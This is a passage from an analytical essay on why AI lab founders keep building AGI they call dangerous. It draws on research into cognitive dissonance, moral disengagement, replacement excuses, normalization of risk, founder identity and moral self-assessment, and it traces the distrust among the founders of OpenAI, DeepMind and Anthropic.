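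Students who had not lied rated the tasks −0.45 on average, while those who had lied for $20 rated them −0.05 and those who had lied for $1 rated them +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith explained that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so those students had little to justify to themselves. They thought the students paid $1 lacked that reason and reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable. Each group had only 20 students, after the researchers discarded the results of 11 others who were suspicious, refused the money or revealed the deception.

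In cognitive dissonance theory, dissonance grows with the ratio *D*/(*D* + *C*), where *D* is everything a person knows that conflicts with what he did, and *C* is everything that supports it. If *D* is 4 and *C* is 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a large payment raises *C* to 16, the ratio falls to 0.2. By this reasoning, a founder who openly wanted to get rich would feel little pressure to change his mind about the danger, while one who believes he took up the work freely and for humanity's sake would feel more.

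Later researchers usually varied how free people felt rather than how much they were paid. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated one such experiment, from 1983, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). The original had found an enormous effect with only 10 students per group. The replication recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Two groups wrote arguments for an unpopular university policy, usually higher tuition. The experimenters reminded one group that they were free to refuse and told the other to go ahead. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics.

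The reminder made students feel freer, but it did not change their opinions. On a nine-point scale, support for the policy averaged 2.60 among students who heard the reminder and 2.66 among those who did not. According to the theory, support should have been clearly higher in the first group.

Critics of the replication pointed out that even the students who were simply given instructions felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that participants in that group had reported feeling even freer in nine earlier experiments, which researchers had counted as support for the theory. They agreed that one failure does not disprove dissonance theory, but worried that the theory is too flexible because it allows people to relieve the discomfort in so many ways, including by deciding that the matter is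 trivial.

The same flexibility means the theory is not much help in explaining founders, because it can fit whether or not their estimates of the danger fall. If Amodei's estimate had fallen after he started Anthropic, dissonance would explain it. He gave 10 to 25 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025, but a supporter of the theory could reply that he relieved the discomfort by deciding that his work was necessary.

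The replication did find one small effect that may matter more. Students who had written in favor of the policy supported it about half a point more than those who had written about something else (2.14), whether or not they had felt free to refuse. They may have persuaded themselves just by thinking up arguments. They also felt more uncomfortable than the other students, but among those who had heard the reminder, the most uncomfortable supported the policy least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discomfort drives the change.

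Those students wrote for no more than five minutes. A founder may spend ten years making the case for his company, and nobody has measured how that affects his beliefs.

The most famous story about dissonance has held up less well than the laboratory work. In 1954 a Chicago-area woman named Dorothy Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Festinger and two colleagues infiltrated the group. In their 1956 book *When Prophecy Fails*, they reported that when no flood came, the believers kept their faith and started seeking converts.

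Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that this was false and that the researchers knew it. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before December. It soon fell apart, and Martin recanted. One of the researchers, Henry Riecken, had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story. Kelly adds that researchers who followed other groups after failed prophecies mostly saw belief and recruitment weaken.

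The case is therefore poor evidence that believers hold their beliefs more firmly when the facts contradict them, though many readers learned to expect this from it. It would also be a poor model for the founders. Martin's prophecy had a date on which everyone could see that it had failed, but a founder who believes that his lab can build AGI safely may not find out that he is wrong until it is too late to change course.

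### Accepting what seems certain

People also tend to think better of things they cannot avoid. Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002) argued in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons* that people find events more desirable as those events seem more likely. The psychologist Kristin Laurin then studied what happens when an expected change arrives. The Association for Psychological Science describes her three field studies in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018).

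In the first study, Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents just before the city restricted the sale of plastic water bottles and 50 just after. The second group liked the ban better, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. In Ontario, she asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where a new law was about to forbid it. She asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and they gave much the same answer. She asked another 121 again two days after it took effect, and they now said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported.

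In the third study, Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency twice before the 2017 inauguration and once in the three days after it. Their ratings rose, even among people who had wanted another candidate or who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony. The increase seemed to depend on how real the presidency had come to feel.

The San Francisco samples were tiny, and a new president may enjoy some goodwill for other reasons. But the studies suggest that the inevitability argument could change how a founder judges AGI, as well as excuse building it. Laurin had found earlier that people rationalize situations in which they feel stuck. Someone convinced that AGI is coming may feel stuck with it and so begin to see it as good. Musk's remarks in June 2025 fit this pattern, since he called AI both unavoidable and probably good.

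Altman and Amodei fit this pattern less well, because both have said that AI is unstoppable and still called it dangerous. The founders also differ from the smokers Laurin studied, who could do nothing about the new law. A founder can close his company, so he will feel stuck only if he believes that closing it would achieve nothing.

### Moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, asked how people with ordinary moral standards do harm without feeling guilty. He thought they usually keep their standards but describe their actions so that the standards do not seem to apply. He called this moral disengagement and listed eight ways of doing it. The table lists each one with the closest thing a founder has said.

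| Bandura's mechanism | How it works | Closest statement by a founder |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy cause | Amodei: giving up AI would leave it to authoritarian powers |
| Euphemistic labeling | A mild name makes the act sound harmless | Amodei: humanity is going through a "rite of passage" |
| Advantageous comparison | The act looks good beside something worse | Altman: better "someone other than Google" |
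| Displacement of responsibility | An authority or outside force is to blame | Altman: "Technology happens because it is possible" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people take part that nobody is to blame | Musk: "it's happening whether I do it or not" |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The harm is small, distant or doubtful | Altman: he did not think "we're all going to go extinct" |
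| Dehumanization | The victims are less than human | No close match |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | No close match |

Founders have said things that resemble six of the eight arguments on Bandura's list, but this proves little, because both honest and guilty people use these arguments. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation will hurt but that the disease would be worse is offering both a moral justification and an advantageous comparison, and she is right. Some of the matches are also loose. Amodei called the rite of passage "turbulent" and wrote at length about its dangers, so he was hardly using a euphemism to hide them.

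The sixth row is the weakest, because people who disregard the consequences of their work do not usually sign statements saying that it might lead to extinction. If the founders are disengaging morally, they do it mainly by shifting responsibility or appealing to a worthy cause, and only occasionally by denying the harm.

Comparing people who do a harmful job with similar people who do not gives better evidence. Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo did this in 2005 with staff at maximum-security prisons in three Southern states. Members of execution teams agreed most with statements that justified executions, denied personal responsibility or dehumanized the condemned. Staff who comforted the families of prisoners and victims rejected them most strongly, and guards who had no part in executions fell in between. This fits the idea that people adopt the beliefs their job requires. But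 prisons may also have picked people for execution teams who already thought that way, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. A comparison of founders with researchers who stayed out of the labs would have the same problem.

### Experiments on "if I don't, someone else will"

Economists have tested the replacement argument more directly than any of these other ideas. In an experiment reported in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020), people could earn money by agreeing to the killing of mice. An earlier working paper with the same title (Falk and Szech, 2017) describes the design and results in detail.

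In an experiment in Bonn, 252 people, most of them university students, watched a short video of mice dying in gas. They learned that each mouse in the experiment was young and healthy and would live for about two years if spared. Some participants decided alone whether to save one mouse or let it die and get €10. The others decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. Each member who chose the money got €10, but if even one did, all eight of the group's mice died.

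Of those who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 percent did, although they were agreeing to the deaths of eight mice instead of one. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all of the groups' mice died.

Falk and Szech explain the difference with a formula. Let *u* be what the €10 is worth to someone, *c* how strongly he objects to causing the deaths, and *p* the chance that his choice decides whether they happen. He takes the money if *u* is greater than *pc*. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him, and his objection is 20 for one mouse's death and 40 for eight. Alone, he refuses, because *p* is 1 and 20 is more than 10. In a group, he takes the money if he thinks there is less than a 25 percent chance that all seven others will refuse.

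Participants behaved roughly as the formula predicts. Of the 17 who guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, only one took it. Participants who thought their own choice was more likely to decide the outcome were less likely to take the money.

Half of the participants put the chance that all seven others would refuse at 10 percent or less. Even these estimates were usually too high. If 41.4 percent of people refuse and groups form at random, the chance that seven others all refuse is 0.414 to the seventh power, or about 0.2 percent. So nearly everyone who thought "the mice will die anyway" was right. But they were right because others were also willing to take the money, and together they caused the deaths.

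Not everybody reasoned like this. About 18 percent of the participants who thought their choice had no chance of mattering still gave up €10 to avoid taking part, much as Williams might have hoped.

A follow-up experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. People could keep €10 or give the charity €15, and in groups of eight, the charity got nothing if even one member kept the money. The money was kept by 39.7 percent of people deciding alone, 58.3 percent of those in groups that chose at the same time, and 72.1 percent of those in groups whose members chose one after another. Once one member of a sequential group had kept the money, nearly everyone after them did too. The charity received donations from none of the 15 simultaneous groups and only two of the 30 sequential ones.

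The researchers then ran a second round that participants had not expected. People in both types of group had learned whether their donation had failed, and the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in one type and 14.2 in the other. The share barely changed among people who decided alone. This suggests that experience of other people's selfishness, and not just practice at being selfish, made the excuse more attractive. A founder who has watched rivals repeatedly ignore calls for restraint has had a similar experience.

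A well-known 2013 mouse experiment by Falk and Szech seemed to show that trading in a market erodes moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result, but after adding further comparisons they concluded that repeated play, not the market, was the cause.

The Bonn experiments are better evidence that people act on the replacement argument than that they deceive themselves with it. To check for self-deception, Falk and Szech asked 87 observers who had no part in the charity decisions to predict the results, and paid them for accuracy. The observers' beliefs about the chance of being decisive were very similar to the participants'. If the participants had invented a convenient belief, the observers should have disagreed with them.

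Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, came closer to testing an excuse on its own. They surveyed 2,414 people in Germany about choices between a cheap product and one that caused less carbon pollution. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train ride. Choosing the flight could earn the participant €25, while choosing the train could lead to a real donation to cut emissions. Some participants read only that seats were available on both and that other people faced the same decision. Others also read a sentence saying that the flight would go anyway and someone else might take the seat.

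People could have worked out almost everything in that sentence for themselves. Yet the preliminary results suggest that such excuses led people to make more selfish choices, especially about travel and clothing, and to see selfish choices as more common and more acceptable. A different excuse, that the seat might go to waste, had an even stronger effect. The founders' closest argument is that abandoning AI would deprive people of its benefits, although curing a fatal disease is a far better reason than filling an empty seat.

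The excuse may lose its power where people agree that the act is wrong. In a 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish action, but were more inclined to use it when there was no such norm. The version published in 2023 under the same title concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann also cite a 2024 experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which people agreed that the excuse was wrong and used it anyway.

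If norms do matter, the founders' environment made it easy to excuse their work by saying that someone else would have done it. A doctor who cloned a human baby could expect little sympathy for that excuse, because nearly everyone in medicine condemned the act. No such norm existed for AGI in 2015, when many gifted people thought building it was the most admirable thing anyone could do. The 2023 statement that many founders signed did not create one, because it did not say building AGI was wrong.

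A founder's choice is much more likely to matter than a Bonn student's was, because there are only a few frontier labs and their leaders know one another. Each student had a 0.2 percent chance of deciding the outcome and no way to talk to the other seven.

### How a workplace makes danger ordinary

Colleagues help shape a founder's attitude to danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people who work together can get used to a risk. The book is a history of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had designed the rocket's joints assuming that hot gas would not damage the seals, but it did so in 1981, on the shuttle program's second flight.

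The engineers studied the damage, concluded that the margin of safety was sufficient, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. When damage recurred, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. At each step, people accepted as normal what would have alarmed them at the beginning. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that cold weather could stiffen the seals. NASA managers challenged their data, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers.

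Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules, and that schedule pressure affected their decisions by shaping what seemed reasonable to them. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Vaughan's account is more disturbing, because it means that conscientious people can cause a disaster through a series of defensible decisions.

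*Making Sense of the Death Race* gives a medical example. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients who had an anesthetic died from it, and the rate stayed there for more than two decades. In the 1980s, anesthesiologists adopted simple monitoring standards and cut the death rate about a hundredfold. The supplement quotes the legal scholars David Hyman and Charles Silver, who think the doctors had grown used to a rate that looked excellent compared with the rest of medicine, and so treated each death as unavoidable bad luck.

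Evidence of the same process in AI would be an early standard that the labs later relaxed. Altman's 2015 posts may contain one. He suggested that, past a certain stage, developers should work only on computers with no network connection. OpenAI now sells systems that browse the web and act on their users' behalf. Altman could fairly reply that these are not yet the superhuman machines he had in mind. But nobody has said when that stage begins, and every release that passes without disaster makes the next one feel safer, just as each successful launch did at NASA.

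After the *Challenger* accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The managers had convinced themselves that the risk was tiny. Leading figures in AI, by contrast, give high estimates of the risk, so people in the labs may have become used to hearing "10 percent" without alarm.

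Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, spent time in the late 1980s with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear warheads. His book *Nuclear Rites* (1996) describes a community that had learned to live with a danger of this size. The scientists held a wide range of political views, and many had come for the equipment and the interesting physics. They told him they designed the weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Some considered this more ethical than working on conventional weapons, which armies do use.

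Gusterson argued that new scientists came to feel this way gradually, through years of shared secrecy and above all through nuclear tests, which he compared to initiation rituals. After months of anxious work, a scientist saw a device explode as he had predicted and came away feeling that people could control such things. People in an AI lab might draw a similar lesson from a successful model release. But the Livermore scientists thought their work prevented catastrophe and did not expect one to happen, while the founders say their own work could cause one.

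### Yudkowsky and Soares on the labs

Yudkowsky and Soares combine several of these ideas in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. They are committed critics who think building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they present much of their account as guesswork. They know some of the people involved and say they spoke to many of the labs' leaders before the labs existed.

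The cynical explanation for why people do risky work is that each person expects to die anyway and might as well get rich first. This seems partly true but overstated, since inventors have often harmed themselves without any such calculation. Thomas Midgley, who promoted leaded gasoline, gave himself lead poisoning. But Midgley insisted that the lead was safe, so his case does not explain people who say in public that their invention may kill them.

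Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers accept the risk partly because they have grown used to high odds of disaster. They compare AI researchers with bridge engineers to show how far the field has drifted from normal engineering. Some object that AI researchers are only guessing at the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a guess can be too low as easily as too high, and that people who can only guess have all the more reason to worry. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the figures, but it does not show that the true risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

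They also suspect ordinary optimism. They imagine a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' letters about specific problems with the site, and puts the chance of any trouble at no more than 20 percent. A veteran could base that figure on past projects, but a beginner is probably just admitting to some risk without wanting to frighten anyone. They think "10 to 25 percent" may be a similar figure. Optimists may also be more likely to start companies, in which case the founders' optimism would reflect selection more than self-deception.

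Their most original suggestion is that some founders do not quite believe what they say. A person's public statements, private thoughts and what he actually expects to happen to him can differ. Someone may accept an argument that AI could kill everyone without ever picturing his own friends dead. Their evidence is Altman's 2015 remark about the "great companies" that would come before the end of the world. They find no grief or horror in it, and call this absence a "missing mood", a phrase borrowed from the economist Bryan Caplan.

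This reads a lot into one remark. Altman also called for heavy spending on AI safety in the same interview, and people do joke about things that frighten them. Some hearsay also points the other way. On the podcast where Harris relayed his friend's summary, Bartlett said, according to The Singju Post's transcript, that a billionaire friend of his had told him some people running AI companies privately put the risk well above 5 percent and felt caught in a race. If that is true, these people think the risk is higher than they say in public.

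Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger argument about China. They point out that people at the labs now often say China would build superintelligence if they did not, but did not say so when OpenAI began. In his email to Musk, Altman named Google as the rival, which supports their claim. The argument stayed the same but the feared rival changed, as happened when scientists at Los Alamos stopped talking about Germany and started talking about Japan. In the founders' defense, Chinese companies were far behind in 2015 and are serious competitors now. The better test is whether a founder who cites China also works for an agreement with it, as Yudkowsky and Soares think a person would if he found both outcomes horrible.

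### Students, founders and critics

The people in these experiments were mostly students and members of the public making small decisions. The founders have thought about the danger for more than a decade, have read the objections, and would die with everyone else if they were wrong. Stakes that high might make them more careful, but might also strengthen their need to believe that they are doing right, and no experiment can put people in that position to find out.

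The effects are also too small to explain any one person's choice. In the mouse experiment, being in a group raised the share of people who took the money by about 13 percentage points. Most of those who took it in a group would presumably have taken it alone, and the data do not show who needed the excuse. Even if founders were as susceptible as the students, we could not tell from the experiment which of them would have acted differently without the replacement argument.

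Critics of the labs can justify themselves too. A researcher who turns down a fortune in stock has a strong motive to keep believing that the work is monstrous, and by Festinger's ratio, the motive grows with the amount he gave up. People who warn about AI for a living also rehearse their arguments constantly, and their friends, income and reputation may depend on the danger being real. At Livermore, Gusterson studied the antinuclear protesters as well as the scientists, and described how the protesters' groups taught them to imagine nuclear war and to fear it.

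Yudkowsky has passed one of the tests he sets for others. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Over the next few years he concluded that superintelligence would probably be lethal by default, and he gave up the plan. He clearly changed his mind in response to argument, at some personal sacrifice. But that was more than twenty years ago, and he has since built his career on the warning, so he would now lose far more by changing his mind again.

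## Identity: seeing oneself as the responsible builder

When Yudkowsky gave up his plan to build superintelligence, he had no customers and hardly any staff to disappoint. A founder who stopped now would lose much more, possibly including their founder identity, which is their understanding of who they are as the maker of a company and what that role demands. If a founder sees themselves as the careful person who has to stay at the frontier because the others there are careless, closing the lab would feel like abandoning a duty, no matter how rich they already were or how much AI worried them.

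### Darwinians, communitarians and missionaries

*Darwinians, Communitarians, and Missionaries* (Fauchart and Gruber, 2011), a leading study of founder identity, draws on 56 interviews with the founders of 49 young Swiss, German and French firms that made skis, bicycles and sportswear. Fauchart and Gruber promised anonymity and asked the founders how they had started, whom they had hired and what they thought of their competitors. They then looked for signs of identity in the answers, because they thought asking about identity directly might lead people to rationalize.

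They found three main types of founder. Darwinians want profit, judge themselves by how professional they are, and compare themselves with competitors. Communitarians want to serve a group they belong to, such as snowboarders, and care about being authentic in that group's eyes. Missionaries want to advance a cause, judge themselves by whether they act responsibly, and have society as a whole in mind. Nineteen of the firms had darwinian founders, 13 had communitarians, 6 had missionaries, and the other 11 had founders who mixed the types.

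Founders of each type ran their firms differently. Eleven of the 19 darwinian firms studied the market before launching a product, and none of the 13 communitarian firms did. One communitarian made every snowboard himself. A missionary who sold sports clothing said that money was "just an engine for an entrepreneur" and that he had built nine schools in India. All six missionaries still spent money on marketing, and some wanted to reach everyone who wears clothes, since more customers meant more people living by their principles. A founder's wish for an enormous company is therefore poor evidence against a missionary identity.

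Fauchart and Gruber chose their founders for variety, so the proportions tell us little about founders in general. They interviewed people at one point in time, so they could not rule out that running a firm had shaped its founder's identity. Effectuation's *Publications Library* lists a 2016 follow-up in which they and two colleagues developed a 15-question scale for the three types and validated it in 13 more countries and regions. The types therefore seem to exist outside Alpine sports, though AI founders are a very unusual group.

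Fauchart and Gruber did not study what makes founders quit, sell or slow down. The table gives inferences from their definitions.

| Type | Would quit if | Would sell if | Would slow down if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Another business promised more | The price was high enough | Going on cost more, for example because of a new law |
| Communitarian | His peers no longer valued the work | The buyer would let the community's work continue | His peers asked him to |
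| Missionary | He decided the company was harming its cause | The buyer could serve the cause better | He thought slowing would help the cause and not a worse rival |

If these inferences are right, a government could stop a darwinian more easily than a missionary. A heavy fine changes a darwinian's calculations, and one darwinian told Fauchart and Gruber that he was "not attached to the product". A missionary who thinks humanity's survival depends on his company might put up with the fine and years of losses. He should be easier to persuade with evidence that the company does harm, if he is willing to believe it.

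The lab founders are hard to classify because they discuss their motives in public, under their own names, and often in answer to a direct question. From these statements, most of them sound like missionaries. In a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic was "providing an example of how to deploy this technology" responsibly, and that being the leading company was valuable because it could pull the others along. The missionaries in the sports industry also wanted their firms to be models for others.

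But in the same interview Amodei described watching a graph that showed roughly when Anthropic would have the most revenue of any AI company. He said he worried about the company losing both its values and its will to win commercially. That mixture would make him a hybrid. Fauchart and Gruber found that some founders became hybrids because they had to satisfy investors, which every frontier lab has to do.

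Sutskever looks more like a pure missionary, since Safe Superintelligence announced at its launch that safe superintelligence would be its only product. Hassabis is partly a communitarian, if his community is science. He sold his company to Google, but a communitarian might accept such a sale if it paid for the research. Musk and Altman are the hardest to classify, because people who worked closely with them disagreed about what they wanted.

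### Four labs founded in distrust

DeepMind began without a serious rival. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about the company, told Yascha Mounk that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety. He agreed with Mounk that at later labs, too, people who wanted to make AI safe repeatedly ended up at the forefront of building it.

Musk did not trust DeepMind with AGI and had fallen out with Google co-founder Larry Page over the subject. According to Fortune (2023), he imagined OpenAI as a nonprofit that would share its work openly and counterbalance Google, and he persuaded Sutskever to join it instead of staying at Google. In a 2016 message quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

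The distrust soon became a reason to hurry. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk emailed his co-founders that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. He said it was far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and he wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency". Musk's words are clear enough, although OpenAI (2024) published the email to defend itself against his lawsuit and its selection is partisan.

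Shortly before OpenAI's launch, Brockman wrote to Musk that he wanted it to enter the field as "a neutral group" and shift the conversation toward humanity winning rather than any one company. He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. The first remark appears in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had decided that AGI would cost billions of dollars, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". According to Futurism, they warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might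 create such a dictatorship, and concluded that it would be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

They applied to Musk the reasoning he had applied to Hassabis, which founders rarely do to their own allies, and their argument did not depend on Musk being a bad man. They did not ask why outsiders should trust OpenAI, but they thought a different structure could prevent anyone from taking control. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to provide that protection. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

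In the 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiation, that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and that they wondered whether AGI was really his main motivation. Two days later, Altman admitted that he had lost a lot of their trust, according to notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis quoted in Transformer.

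Musk had replied the same day, "This is the final straw", in an email reprinted by Internal Tech Emails. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up.

Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining with Musk and Altman when they wrote their email, so it is better evidence of how the founders saw one another than of what Musk and Altman wanted. It also shows how Sutskever and Brockman saw themselves, because they wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, the negotiation would turn out to have been "the highest stakes conversation the world has seen". People who believe that about their own meetings will find it hard to leave the outcome to someone else.

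Musk left OpenAI's board five months later. By 2024 he was running xAI and suing OpenAI. In a post that year, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others described him as someone they had deeply admired, who "inspired us to aim higher, then told us we would fail".

Amodei has given two explanations for leaving OpenAI. In 2023 he said that he and some colleagues trusted one another, wanted to work together and shared two beliefs, that AI would keep improving as developers added computing power and that more computing power alone would not make it safe. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) summed this up as a wish to build a more trusted model. In the June 2026 interview, he said that disagreements over safety alone would not have made him leave. He said he left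 because he had come to feel that people at OpenAI were dishonest and that their values were "not what they say they are".

Both explanations could be true, and Amodei may just have been more tactful in 2023. But he gave the second after five years of competing with OpenAI, which could have made him remember the quarrel as worse than it was, so the earlier explanation deserves at least equal weight.

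Fauchart and Gruber saw similar breakups on a smaller scale. In one ski company, a darwinian and a communitarian argued repeatedly about how to make and sell the skis, until the darwinian left for the soft drink industry and his partner started another ski firm. Founding teams with clashing identities usually thought they just had differences of opinion, but Amodei came to believe that the trouble at OpenAI was people's character. If he was right, more discussion would not have helped, though he may have mistaken an ordinary disagreement for bad faith and started another frontier lab because of it.

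Sutskever was the next to leave OpenAI, in May 2024. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence, promising to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. After the board dismissed Altman, anonymous sources had told Bloomberg that he and Sutskever disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do. In 2025, Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

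All this started with a fear of Google and of Hassabis that may have been mistaken. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they have heard of people who were so scared of Hassabis that they felt they had to start their own labs. Yet, with low confidence, they consider him the least bad of the lab heads and the only one they have seen consistently keep his word. Amodei, who has known Hassabis for 15 years, counts him among the people he trusts.

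OpenAI's founders could reply that Hassabis's character was not the only issue. Google, his employer, could have overruled or replaced him, and even an honest man in sole charge of AGI might have been dangerous. That is a good argument for some check on DeepMind, but it does not show that the check had to be a second lab trying to build AGI first.

### Roose's portraits and Cowen's model

*How to think about the AI gods*, by Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei (2026), summarizes the portraits in Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* for business readers. VandeHei drew on the book and on Roose's interviews, and his phrasing is probably blunter than Roose's.

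In this account, Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. His hero is one of its main characters, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later urged other physicists to keep their research on it secret. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb. In 1945, with Germany defeated, he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender. Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, who thought that once physicists knew how to make the weapon, America had to build it or lose to the Nazis.

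Szilard's life appeals to someone in Amodei's position because Szilard both promoted the bomb and warned against it, and could see these as parts of a single duty. Someone who took Rotblat as his hero would have a model for walking out. But Szilard's story is a troubling precedent. Germany was far from having a bomb, and by the time Szilard wanted to restrain the American one, the army controlled it and his petition never reached President Truman. Amodei could say that he has learned from this, since, unlike Szilard, he runs the organization that builds the technology. The same lesson would give him a strong reason never to give up control of Anthropic.

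VandeHei describes Amodei as a man who thinks he must get to the bomb before reckless people do, and finds it unclear whether the reckless people are in China or at OpenAI. An American law that bound both Anthropic and OpenAI could remove Amodei's reason to race if he mainly fears Altman, but not if he mainly fears China.

Roose portrays Altman as a gifted persuader with an unshakable faith in building ever larger systems. Many former colleagues complain that he tells different people different things, and they wonder what he really wants. Sutskever and Brockman made a similar complaint to Altman in 2017, so it predates the resentments of recent years. Still, several of the people who make this complaint are now his competitors. We learn from it that colleagues could not work out Altman's motives, but very little about what those motives are.

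Hassabis is the scientist of the three. He had expected researchers and world leaders to oversee AGI's development in a single lab and show it to the public only once they had solved the big problems. He also doubted that larger language models would lead to AGI. VandeHei presents him as the most tortured of the three, a purist who has to sprint in a race he did not want. If that is accurate, the inevitability argument fits his experience better than it fits Altman's, because other people started the race.

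The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), who read Roose's book before publication, argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Musk cannot be just about money, because each already has plenty. He thinks each sincerely believes that the world would be better off if his own company won. "So when these CEOs plead altruism, you should actually believe them", he writes. He adds that they are selfish about power, by which he means the ability to get things done, and that they see little difference between their own power and the public good. In his view, they worry about safety, but less than they worry about losing.

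This model fits the events of September 2026 well. The labs endorsed slowing down together, which would preserve their positions, while continuing to spend heavily on computing power. Cowen considers this spending the real test of any theory about them. But a founder who cared only about profit would also buy as many chips as he could, so the spending does not show whether the altruism is sincere. Having plenty of money does not stop people from wanting more, either. Even if Cowen is right that the founders are sincere, many people with power would like to believe that their power is good for the world.

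### How people rate their own morality

Psychologists have good evidence that ordinary people overrate their own goodness. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2017), Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on moral traits, such as honesty, and on traits related to sociability or competence.

People who rate themselves above average may be reasoning sensibly. They know a lot about their own conduct and little about other people's, so they might cautiously place the average person near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore estimated how much of the gap between each person's ratings of self and others this caution could justify, and treated the rest as irrational. Virtually everyone, including people with low self-esteem, inflated their moral qualities, and did so more than they inflated their sociability or competence.

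Tappin and McKay could not check how moral their participants were, but an earlier experiment by Nicholas Epley and David Dunning, in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), compared people's predictions with their later behavior. Before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, 83 percent of the students surveyed said they would buy at least one daffodil, and on average they expected 56 percent of their fellow students to do so. When 43 percent bought one, the students had overestimated their peers by 13 percentage points and themselves by 40.

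Nobody has run such a test on AI founders, and buying a daffodil is very different from running a frontier lab. But if founders are like other people, they probably judge their rivals more accurately than themselves. Musk and Altman could therefore both be right to doubt each other.

### At most one lab can be the safest

If the heads of five labs each believe their own lab is the safest, at least four of them are wrong. A founder might accept this and still feel sure that he is the one who is right. His confidence would be useful evidence only if the head of the safest lab were much more likely to feel it than the others.

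Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five labs starts with a 20 percent chance of being the safest. The head of the safest lab has a 95 percent chance of believing that his lab is the safest, and the head of any other lab has a 90 percent chance of believing the same about his own. Learning that a founder holds this belief then raises the probability that he is right from 20 percent to only about 21 percent. If the heads of the other labs had a 10 percent chance of holding it, the probability would rise to about 70 percent. Tappin and McKay's results suggest that the first case is much closer to the truth.

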